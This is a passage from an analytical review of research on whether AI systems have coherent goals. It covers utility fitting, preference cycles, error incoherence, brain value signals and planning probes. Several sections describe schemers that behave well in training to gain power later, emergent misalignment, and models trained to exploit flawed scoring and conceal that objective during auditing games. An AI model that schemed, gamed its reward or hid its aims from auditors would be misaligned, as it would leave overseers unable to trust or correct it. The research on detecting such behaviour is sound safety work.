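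where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the language model should choose *x* 84 per cent of the time.

If a model chooses by one ranking, the fitted utilities should predict its test choices, and there should be few cycles, in which it prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples on average, because two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. In the largest language models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples were cyclic. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fewer cycles and made more decisive choices, and the utilities fitted their choices better.

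The utilities also helped predict answers to some other questions. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

### How long a ranking is

Every policy fits some reward function, so finding utilities that fit a model's choices would mean little if an outcome's utility could change from one comparison to the next. Mazeika and colleagues' result is informative because each outcome has to keep the same utility in every comparison. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and listing a preference for each takes 124,750 bits, at one bit per pair. A strict ranking of the outcomes determines the same preferences in log₂(500!), or about 3,767 bits, which makes it a real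 pattern by Dennett's test.

The ranking is still a list, though. It takes 7.5 bits per outcome, and adding a new outcome means finding out where it belongs. A single goal such as "save as many lives as possible" would take a fixed number of bits and would also determine the rank of outcomes that nobody had asked about. If the second neighbour replaced her notebook with a ranking of everything the woman might do in a morning, her notes would be shorter and more consistent, but she would still not have mentioned the 7.52. Mazeika and colleagues therefore give much stronger evidence for a single order of preference than any they give for a single short goal.

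One part of their work does look for something shorter. For outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as the number of lives saved in a given country, they fitted

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*,

which needs two numbers per country however many quantities they ask about. The curves fitted well in many cases, and they imply exchange rates. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, seemed to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If both countries had *a* = 1, that rate would correspond to a difference of 2.3 between their values of *b*.

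### Changing the form of the question

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o ranked countries only because the question forced it to. They had the model compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. The four-point scale required it to favour one country or the other, and the resulting ranking was uneven, much as in the earlier study. The five-point scale added a middle option, "No preference", which GPT-4o chose for every pair.

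A person who values two lives equally may still pick the same one every time they are forced to choose. Khan and colleagues' result suggests that GPT-4o's ranking could consist of such tie-breaks. But breaking ties wouldn't produce an exchange rate of ten to one, because one life against ten is not a tie for someone who values all lives equally. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't directly test that figure. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny favouring any country if asked outright. "No preference" could be such a denial, learned in training, or it could be the better guide to how the model would treat people. Neither experiment can show which, because both only asked the model questions.

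Khan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all from 2024 or early 2025, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. When models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, asking for reasons before the rating shifted the preference between long-term and short-term attitudes by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

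A single-goal account can allow for such effects by putting them in the planner, as it would for a creature that prefers left turns when two routes are equally short, but it then needs extra bits for each effect. Mazeika and colleagues removed the effect of order by averaging over both orders. This is reasonable for estimating utilities, but it leaves that effect out of the account of what the model does.

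### More of the same good

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested newer models on outcomes outside the original list. They argue that utilities are too easy to fit to a fixed set of choices, and that coherent values should also predict what happens when an outcome gets better or worse. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and had Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in 2026, write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They kept 100 of these seven-step ladders after checks by people and another model.

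Each step was then paired with each of 30 fixed outcomes 20 times. A model with coherent values should choose a higher step over a given outcome at least as often as it chooses a lower one. The choice rates for the seven steps form a curve for each outcome, and Ajayi and colleagues counted how many of these curves never fell.

| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) |
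|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5 per cent. When models chose directly between steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time, so confusion about which step was better doesn't explain the reversals. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, an older and much weaker model, scored 60 per cent. All three GPT-5.4 models did better when they could reason before answering.

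This measure fails a curve that dips once by a small amount, even if it otherwise rises steadily. But it passes the flat curve of a model that picks the ladder's outcome at all seven steps, or at none of them. Ajayi and colleagues remark that Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect choices that the changes never affected. By contrast, the base version of GLM-4.5, which had only been through the initial training on text, scored low. Only 10.1 per cent of its curves never fell, although 87.4 per cent showed a statistically significant trend.

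Ajayi and colleagues also found that the step on the ladder helped to predict choices they had set aside for testing. So the models respond to how good an outcome is, but not consistently enough for one fixed set of utilities to explain every comparison. The failures were most common for outcomes about religion and personal freedom and least common for those about life and species, so one set of values might summarize a model's choices well on some subjects and poorly on others.

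### Several rankings at once

A person who is generous on some days and strict on others may rank options consistently on each day, but an observer who pooled the days could find cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, ask whether language models' inconsistencies also come from mixing several consistent rankings. They gave seven open-weight models every pair of items within each of four 50-item sets. Depending on the set, the models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger American city, or the isotope with the longer half-life.

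The observer might give each item one score and add the same kind of independent noise to every score. Under that assumption, a model that chooses *i* over *j* at least half the time, and *j* over *k* at least half the time, must choose *i* over *k* at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. All seven models broke this rule significantly, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed.

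This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' model, which gives each outcome its own variance. If outcomes A, B and C have average values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and variances of 8, 0.1 and 0.1, then B beats C 87 per cent of the time, but A beats C only 64 per cent, because A's value varies so much. A single ranking can therefore break the rule without any cycle. A true cycle is more serious, and Chawla and colleagues report one in GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

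They then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. For each choice, the mixture first picks ranking *k* with probability π_k, then makes a noisy choice according to that ranking. The effective number of rankings is

*k*_eff = exp( −Σ π_k ln π_k ),

which is 2 for two equally common rankings and 1.38 if one of them has 90 per cent of the weight.

| Source of the choices | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations |
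|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B (2026) | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (2025) | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 |

Gemma 4's single moral ranking favors protecting children and pregnant women. The mixture of rankings usually predicted pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

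Each added ranking reduces the number of bits saved over listing every preference separately. A ranking of 50 items takes 214 bits, so five take 1,071, while listing a preference for each of the 1,225 pairs takes 1,225. These figures ignore how strongly a model prefers one item to another, but they show that five rankings are almost as long as the list. Accurate predictions for unseen pairs are better evidence that the rankings capture a pattern.

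Several models also needed more than one ranking for city populations, where there is a right answer, so the pattern isn't limited to values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver near the top in some rankings and 41st in another. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities, and say that nobody has independently checked what the inferred rankings represent.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) supports a single ranking more often. Five models each faced 12 sets of moral choices, and the choices in 36 of the 60 sets fitted one order. No model fitted one order in all 12 sets, and there was little sign that the models were switching between several orders. The test used only which option each model chose more often, whereas Chawla and colleagues' single ranking also had to predict how often the model chose it, so the same choices could pass this test but fail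 their stricter one.

### Choices with consequences

In most of these experiments the model's answer has no consequences, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models carry out the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models, ranging in ability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. Some trials offered a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, and others between two questions to answer or two pieces of professional work. More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences, which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' finding and conflicts with Ajayi and colleagues'. But the tests differ, and a model can rank a fixed set of tasks without cycles and still respond erratically when one of them changes slightly.

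Wang and colleagues also tried to explain the models' preferences by features of the questions. All 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such a question had about a 14 per cent chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar question of the reference kind. The analysis used 15 features with 48 levels in all. With one level of each feature as the reference, that leaves 33 numbers to estimate, far fewer than a separate score for each of the 514 questions. The analysis is a step towards explaining why a model ranks questions as it does, but 15 concerns are still not one goal, and the models agreed only moderately on how to label the questions.

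Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model would work harder for something it ranked highly. For seven models, among them GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus, they fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

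Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2 per cent of cases, no better than chance. The models could have done better, because work done after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with work done under the ordinary prompt. The prize also affected their work in some cases. When winning would fund something harmful, their work beat work done with no stated outcome only 40.5 per cent of the time.

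If one goal explained both what a model chooses and how hard it works, the high-ranked outcomes should have affected the models' effort, and they did not. The test may have been too weak to show an effect, since three of its four groups of outcomes consisted of saving lives, so even the low-ranked outcomes in those groups were good. Still, knowing these models' utilities does not help an observer predict their work, and the observer must account separately for how they respond to encouragement.

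### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system that fails because it wants something else should tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to ask whether errors look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They run a model many times on the same task, usually at least 30, and split its average error into

error = bias² + variance.

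Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Their "error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median length, the longer answers had less consistent errors but similar accuracy, so the effect was not only due to hard questions taking longer.

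Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but a system that acts in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

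The measure depends partly on how often the model succeeds. If a program passes a single test with probability *p*, its squared error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its incoherence is exactly *p*. A program that fails once in a hundred runs scores 0.99, even if the failure has a systematic cause. This doesn't explain the result for longer reasoning, where accuracy was similar, but it is a reason to be careful when comparing models of different ability.

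Neither bias nor variance measures goals directly. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has high bias, but it may just have learned the wrong date. A model with a steady goal can have high variance if it tries a different plan each time and some of the plans fail. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear targets, on which they think training had not rewarded the wrong thing. They expect bias to matter more where training has done so. Their results count against explaining these models' errors by a single hidden aim, but they are weaker evidence about systems trained towards a badly chosen goal.

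### Whether training favours short goals

An observer would have more reason to assume that a model has a short goal if training tended to produce short goals. This matters because more than one goal can fit the same training. Langosco and colleagues, for example, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "reach the end" had fitted the training equally well, and the agent had learned the second. Reaching the end may be the simpler goal for a network, but one case can't show that the agent learned it for that reason.

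The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines arguments of this kind in *Scheming AIs*, his report on whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power later. Some researchers think training would favour such schemers because it favours simple goals, and a great many goals, including very simple ones, could motivate scheming. Carlsmith finds that people use "simple" in at least three senses:

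- the length of the program someone would need to rewrite what the network does in an ordinary programming language;
- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, that it uses to do it;
- having a high probability in advance.

Simplicity can be measured by the length of a rewritten program, but that length depends on the programming language. The usual reply is that lengths in different languages differ only by a constant, and Carlsmith doubts that this settles anything. Calling a goal simple because it is probable makes "simple goals are more probable" true by definition. He therefore mostly measures simplicity in parameters. Training plausibly favours simplicity in this sense, because a network that uses fewer parameters for one job has more left for others that earn reward. He also cites the bias of networks with randomly set parameters towards simple functions.

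Even so, he expects the differences in simplicity between goals to be tiny. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters and uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, so leaving one out would save a millionth of the network. A capable model will need most of these concepts anyway to understand the world, so the relevant difference is how many extra parameters it needs to turn a concept into a goal. It may need little more than a pointer to the concept. If there are 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of the network.

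Under a simplicity prior, however, a 50-bit difference makes the simpler goal about 10¹⁵ times more likely. The prior would be a good guide to trained networks only if each extra bit halved the chance that training produced a goal, and Carlsmith doesn't assume that it does. He points out that if selection for simplicity were very strong, and "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training on gold coins should produce systems with that goal. He finds this hard to believe, and suspects that whatever was prominent during training matters more.

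Carlsmith also gives a reason why a preference for simplicity might help with facts but not with goals. Training may favour simple functions because real patterns tend to be simple, so a network with that bias predicts well. But unless some moral theory is objectively true, there are no true goals to discover, so simple goals have no similar advantage. If he is right, the success of simple theories in science is little reason to expect a machine to have simple goals.

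### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In one experiment, language models do seem to have learned a general rule rather than a narrower one. In 2025 Betley and colleagues further trained models on examples of insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), this effect is different from becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have found it in models of many families and sizes.

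A follow-up by Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the broad behaviour with a narrow version, such as giving bad medical advice but answering everything else normally. They could train the narrow version only by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The broad version fitted the training examples better for the same amount of change to the network, and it survived random disturbances better. Simplicity could explain these results, because "give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice about medicine". If there were 1,000 subjects, naming one would add about 10 bits to the rule.

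Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for other solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no run that fitted the examples equally well but behaved better on other subjects. They could also use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. So the result depends on both what the model had already learned and the new examples, and a rule that is short for one network may be long for another.

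A rival explanation is that the model adopts a familiar character. Ajayi and colleagues describe the view that language models learn many characters from their training text and play one of them in a conversation. Someone who quietly hands over dangerous code is probably malicious or careless in other ways too, so the examples may make the model more likely to play such a character. This explanation is also simple in a way, because a model that has already learned the character only has to select it. But a character is a set of traits, which may include spite, boasting and bad advice without any goal that connects them.

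The effect may also be less stable than either explanation suggests. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove it almost at once, but much of this improvement turned out to depend on the length of the answers. With lengths matched and the content unchanged, the experimenters could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the measured effect changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers, and that the scores didn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

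A model that wanted to do harm would be expected to do it whenever it could. Zhang and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions, so an explanation based on that one goal would also need a list of the questions the model still answers well.

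## What looking inside a system adds

Whether a model's uneven misbehaviour comes from one goal or from a set of habits depends partly on what happens inside the model. Sober's test uses correlations in behaviour as evidence of an inner state, but researchers can sometimes look for the state directly. They can read every parameter of a neural network and record from single cells in a monkey's brain. How much they learn about goals this way depends on how much of the data they can interpret.

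### Three levels of access

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an observer can run the system in any situation and see what it does, which at best gives the whole policy. White-box access also shows the algorithm inside. One reader compared it to stepping through a program's source code with every variable and function name replaced by a random string. The observer can see that module A calls module B, but not what either is for. Structured white-box access adds labels that identify each module's role, such as "beliefs", "preferences" or "action selector".

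An observer with complete access to one level of a system knows everything about that level, but has difficulty inferring the next level up. Many algorithms produce the same policy. For example, a programmer can always add a calculation whose result the program never uses. Engineers who reconstruct a mechanism from its inputs and outputs choose whichever model suits their purpose, or decide in advance which kinds of model to consider. Armstrong thinks that preferring short algorithms also works well here.

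Armstrong thinks this approach fails when the observer tries to label the parts. Suppose observations flow into two modules, and both feed a third that picks the action. Swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" leaves the diagram unchanged. The observer can also shrink those two modules to wires that only pass information on, and call everything else the action selector. The result is almost the indifferent pair, one of the degenerate pairs, and Armstrong argues that it has a shorter description because it doesn't have to specify where the modules begin and end.

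A reader objected that boundaries take few bits to specify, and that dividing a program into reusable parts usually shortens it. In describing a hockey match, for example, it helps to separate each team's aim from its skills, because only the aim has to change when the teams switch ends. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a description most may not be the one between preferences and everything else, which people find easy to make because they already have a theory of mind. The hockey example is persuasive for a system that pursues one goal in changing conditions, which is also where attributing a goal saves the most bits in the maze.

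Armstrong chooses between labels using what he calls structural assumptions, which extend the idea of normative assumptions to the parts of a system. One is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, so observations should affect the preferences module less. Another, for people, is that a red face and shouting mean anger. The observer has to supply these assumptions too, because even the unlabelled algorithm doesn't contain them.

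Another reader doubted that a system must have a preferences module. A system might have parameters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and its preferences might be a function *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) that only onlookers calculate. "She wants the 7.52" could then be a good summary of the woman's memories, habits and moods even if no part of her brain corresponded to it. The reply was that every model is some onlooker's inference, including the model of where the system ends and its surroundings begin.

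Some inferences about a system's goals are tied more closely to its mechanism than others. Experimenters can look for a single part that holds the goal. If there is one, altering it should change everything the system does for the sake of that goal. There may be no such part if the goal is only an observer's summary of what the system does.

### Two tic-tac-toe players

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah imagines two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses the rules to search ahead from the current board, assuming both sides will make their best moves. The other looks up each position in a table and plays the move listed there. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program then plays the new game perfectly, while the other keeps using the old table and loses to almost anyone.

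An observer with white-box access could predict this before the rules changed. Tic-tac-toe has 4,520 unfinished positions that can arise in play, so a table that specifies one of at most nine moves for each takes up to about 14,300 bits. Reversing the searching program's goal takes little more than a minus sign, but somebody would have to work out the table again for the new rules. A program with two tables could match the searching program under both sets of rules, but each further variant of the game would need another table.

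If the situations the two programs in the example can meet include games with reversed rules, the programs have different policies, and an experimenter could discover this from their behaviour alone. Looking inside saves the experimenter from having to think of the right test.

Shah suggests that a system is goal-directed if an observer can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. He doesn't define having a goal as searching for the best action. A program that searched for actions beginning with the letter A wouldn't have what most people would call a goal, and he thinks many people have goals without choosing their actions by such a search.

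An observer may describe a system as pursuing a goal mainly because they don't know how it works. Someone who can name the weekday of any date seems less remarkable once they explain the method. Similarly, an observer who learns how a program works can often replace "it is trying to win" with more detailed predictions about where it will succeed and fail.

### A table for every conversation

If the table covered every situation the system could ever meet, changing the rules would no longer expose it. The philosopher Ned Block used a table like this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that behaviour can't settle whether a system is intelligent. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just a capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anybody says. His counterexample is a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length. Even if a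 judge had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, ten turns would require about 10³⁰ entries. Nobody could build the machine, but his argument only requires it to be possible in principle.

He concludes that two systems could be alike in everything they do and everything they would do in other circumstances, though one is fully intelligent and the other not at all. He calls this view psychologism. It doesn't require intelligent systems to work as people do. If Martians behaved like us but processed information quite differently, he would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

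A similar argument applies to goals, although having a goal isn't the same as being intelligent. If a searching program has the goal of winning and a table that gives the same moves doesn't, even complete black-box access can't always show whether a system has a goal. One reply to Shah's example was that making the table took goal-directed behaviour, since somebody chose those moves because they win. Shah agreed, but said the goal needn't be inside the system.

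Orseau and colleagues are much more willing to attribute a goal to a system that only reacts, such as the Go network that plays without searching ahead. They define agency relative to an observer, so learning that a system only reacts doesn't make the goal description wrong, though it may give the observer a better way to predict the system's behavior.

Block and Orseau and colleagues are partly answering different questions. An opponent choosing a reply to the Go network's next move can treat it as a player that wants to win. But predicting how the network would cope with reversed rules requires knowing what produces its moves, because a network that learned good reactions to ordinary Go has no obvious way to work out new ones.

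### Adding internal evidence to description length

The two-part description length can include internal evidence as a third term:

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) + *L*(*I* | *H*, *D*).

Here *D* is the system's behaviour and *I* is a record of what happens inside it. Two accounts that fit the behaviour equally well may differ in how well they predict the internal record.

Suppose an observer has two accounts of the creature in the maze. In the first, the creature works out a route before each move. In the second, it retrieves the move from memory. The memory account is 20 bits shorter in the observer's language. The observer takes a reading of the creature's internal activity at each move. If the route account gives each actual reading a probability of 0.9 and the memory account gives it 0.5, each reading favours the route account by log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. After 24 readings, the route account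 has the shorter total description.

The observer might instead find a stored table of 100 moves. The table takes up 200 bits of memory, but if every entry lies on a shortest route to the same cell, the observer can still describe its contents in 56.6 bits using a goal and a planner. By Dennett's test, the goal is a real pattern in the table. It is probably also a clue to how the table came to exist. But the creature doesn't use the goal to choose its moves, and it won't work out a new route if somebody moves a wall.

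Internal readings don't help rule out the reversed twin. Suppose an observer finds a quantity in the woman's brain that rises as she gets closer to the 7.52, and a process that picks whichever step raises it most. The quantity could measure how much she wants what is coming or how much she dreads it. Both accounts give the same probability to every reading because they describe the same cells doing the same things.

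To tell which end of the scale means "wanted", the observer needs a rule about what counts as wanting. One plausible rule is that people want an outcome if it makes them repeat whatever they did to get it. The observer could then test which end fits the rule, but the rule itself is one of Armstrong's structural assumptions.

### Value signals in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for such a quantity in the brain. Economists often assume that people compare options on a single scale of value. According to *Representations of Value in the Brain*, anyone who accepts that assumption should expect an abstract value signal in the nervous system, and researchers caused great excitement when they began to find activity that matched one. Levy and Glimcher argued in 2012 that the brain uses such a signal as a common currency for comparing different kinds of goods.

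*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) reviews evidence from brain scans, in which two regions stand out, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Their activity rises with the expected value of what people are offered, whether food, money or an attractive face, and it predicts how people trade these things against each other. In one study described in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, activity in part of the prefrontal region tracked the exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

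The signal also seems not to depend on how the options are presented. In *Common Sense in Choice* (Shuster and Levy, 2018), people chose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard. A program trained to read value from brain activity in one type of trial could also read it in the other, whichever type it was trained on.

*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes recordings from single cells in monkeys choosing between juices. Separate groups of cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, encode the value of each juice on offer, which juice the monkey chose, and the value of that juice.

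Evidence on whether animals need these cells to choose is mixed. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites experiments that used electrical stimulation to causally link values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex to choices. But *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging or silencing the region gave conflicting results, and that several other regions also represent value. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silencing the medial part of the region left choices unchanged.

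Hayden and Niv argued in 2021 that a brain can choose well without representing the value of its options. According to Sripada, one of their arguments concerns policy gradient methods, which are learning procedures that adjust an agent's tendencies to act. A standard version of the adjustment is

θ ← θ + α *G* ∇ log π_θ(*a* | *s*),

where θ is the set of adjustable numbers behind the policy, *a* is the action taken in situation *s*, *G* is the total reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. Actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent then acts on these tendencies without looking up what any action is worth.

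In rock-paper-scissors, such an agent may learn to play each move a third of the time. Hayden and Niv say that these tendencies "cannot be read out as action values", and a short calculation supports this. Against an opponent who also plays each move a third of the time, every move wins, loses and draws equally often, so all three have an expected value of 0. An agent that chose by those values alone would have no reason to prefer an equal mixture to playing rock every time.

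Sripada replies that the learned tendencies do carry information about value, because following them maximises it. This doesn't help an observer much, since every policy maximises some reward function. His stronger reply is that the total reward *G* adds up different kinds of reward on one scale, so the agent uses a common currency while it learns, even if it doesn't use one when it chooses. What an observer finds inside may therefore depend on when they look. The rats that kept pressing the lever for spoiled food after long training may have been acting on tendencies that food had shaped, without still using the food's value to choose.

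Hayden and Niv also argue that people often choose by heuristics, or rules of thumb, because calculating the value of every option would take too much work. Sripada accepts that the brain could use such rules, or simple rankings, for some kinds of choice. He treats the common currency as a claim about mechanisms, one that evidence could refute in one area without refuting it in others. By contrast, utility in economics only describes a pattern of preferences, as do the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models. Such a utility would still fit a system's choices even if nothing inside the system encoded it.

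One of Sripada's arguments for a common currency is an appeal to parsimony. For ten goods, a brain that stored an exchange rate for each pair would need 45 numbers, while a brain that stored one value per good would need ten. Like Miller's links through thirst, this is a reason to expect a single quantity rather than an observation of one.

A common scale also doesn't imply a single goal. In the learning models Sripada describes, the reward function includes several aims, such as nourishment and safety, and value is their weighted sum. If the woman's brain works like this, she may have one value signal and still walk to the station for several reasons. Finding the signal would show how she compares catching the train with enjoying the walk, but it wouldn't by itself show how much either contributes.

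### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Experimenters can alter a neural network much more precisely than a brain. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had no built-in model of what its moves would lead to and had learned from 250 million steps of play. It played as if it planned, but a complicated set of learned reactions might have produced the same play.

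Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner would keep track of two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if it ever does.

They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read these facts from the network's internal activity. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers and used the activity for one square, so it had little capacity to compute a plan itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board.

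Bush and colleagues drew the readings as arrows on the board, and the arrows usually joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route. When the experimenters made the player stand still for five steps before its first move, its internal routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

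These results show that the network contains information about its future moves. To find out whether it uses that information, Bush and colleagues changed it. A probe has a list of 32 numbers, *w*, for each possible reading, such as "never" or "left". Adding this list to the network's activity *g* at one square,

*g*′ = *g* + *w*,

pushes the network towards representing that reading there. The experimenters built levels with a short route and a long one. They added "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the player solved the level by the long route. In some levels the routes were for the player to walk, and in others they were for pushing a box.

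| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe (%) | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's route, random probe (%) | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe (%) | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random probe (%) | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random probes provide a baseline, since any large enough disturbance might sometimes send the player the long way round. The trained probes worked much better, although the difference was smaller for boxes in the first layer. Small changes in a few places produced a different plan, which the player carried out over many moves, so the plan is more than an onlooker's summary of the player's behavior.

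However, the experiment found part of a planner, not a separate representation of the goal. The probes tested for future moves, and none tested for "every box on a target". The player still solved the level after every successful intervention, so that goal remained intact. It may be stored somewhere, or it may exist only as a tendency for the routes to end at targets.

Bush and colleagues also chose the two facts before they looked inside the network, so a network that planned using other facts could have failed their test. They report evidence of planning in a second game and in a network of a different design, but leave open whether general-purpose agents learn to plan in other kinds of environment.

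Arghal and colleagues probed the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model they had tested on reaching a goal square in a grid. They recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and several of the model's next moves. The activity held more of the map and longer plans before the model reasoned in words, and more about the next move afterwards.

A map like this can help separate what a system wants from what it believes. If the model heads for the wrong square, the map may show that the model is wrong about where the goal is. The model's moves were broadly consistent with its own map, so an observer who compared them only with the real grid could mistake a false belief for a lack of purpose.

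### Searching for hidden objectives

Language models used in conversation have no grid on which to draw a plan, so researchers often plant a behaviour in a model and see whether others can find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran such an "auditing game". They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how a system scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it.

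A single objective, such as getting a high score in training, can connect habits that seem unrelated. If the scoring system happened to favour compliments and long lists, a model with that objective would produce both. An auditor who found the objective, instead of recording the two habits as separate preferences, could also predict new habits from other flaws in the scoring system.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared levels of access using many more models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and scepticism about AI regulation, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it, which made 56 models. In each run, an investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned one model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The run succeeded if any guess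 was right. They did 16 runs for each combination of model and set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Conversation alone | 35.5 |
| Conversation and many continuations of raw text | 58.0 |
| Conversation and many messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2 |
| Conversation and many replies with openings chosen for the model | 51.6 |
| Conversation and changes to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3 |

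Only the last row involves looking or reaching inside the model. Other white-box tools did better than that one, but how much they helped depended on how the model had been trained. The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained on documents describing the behaviour, with the milder training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, with the same training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points.

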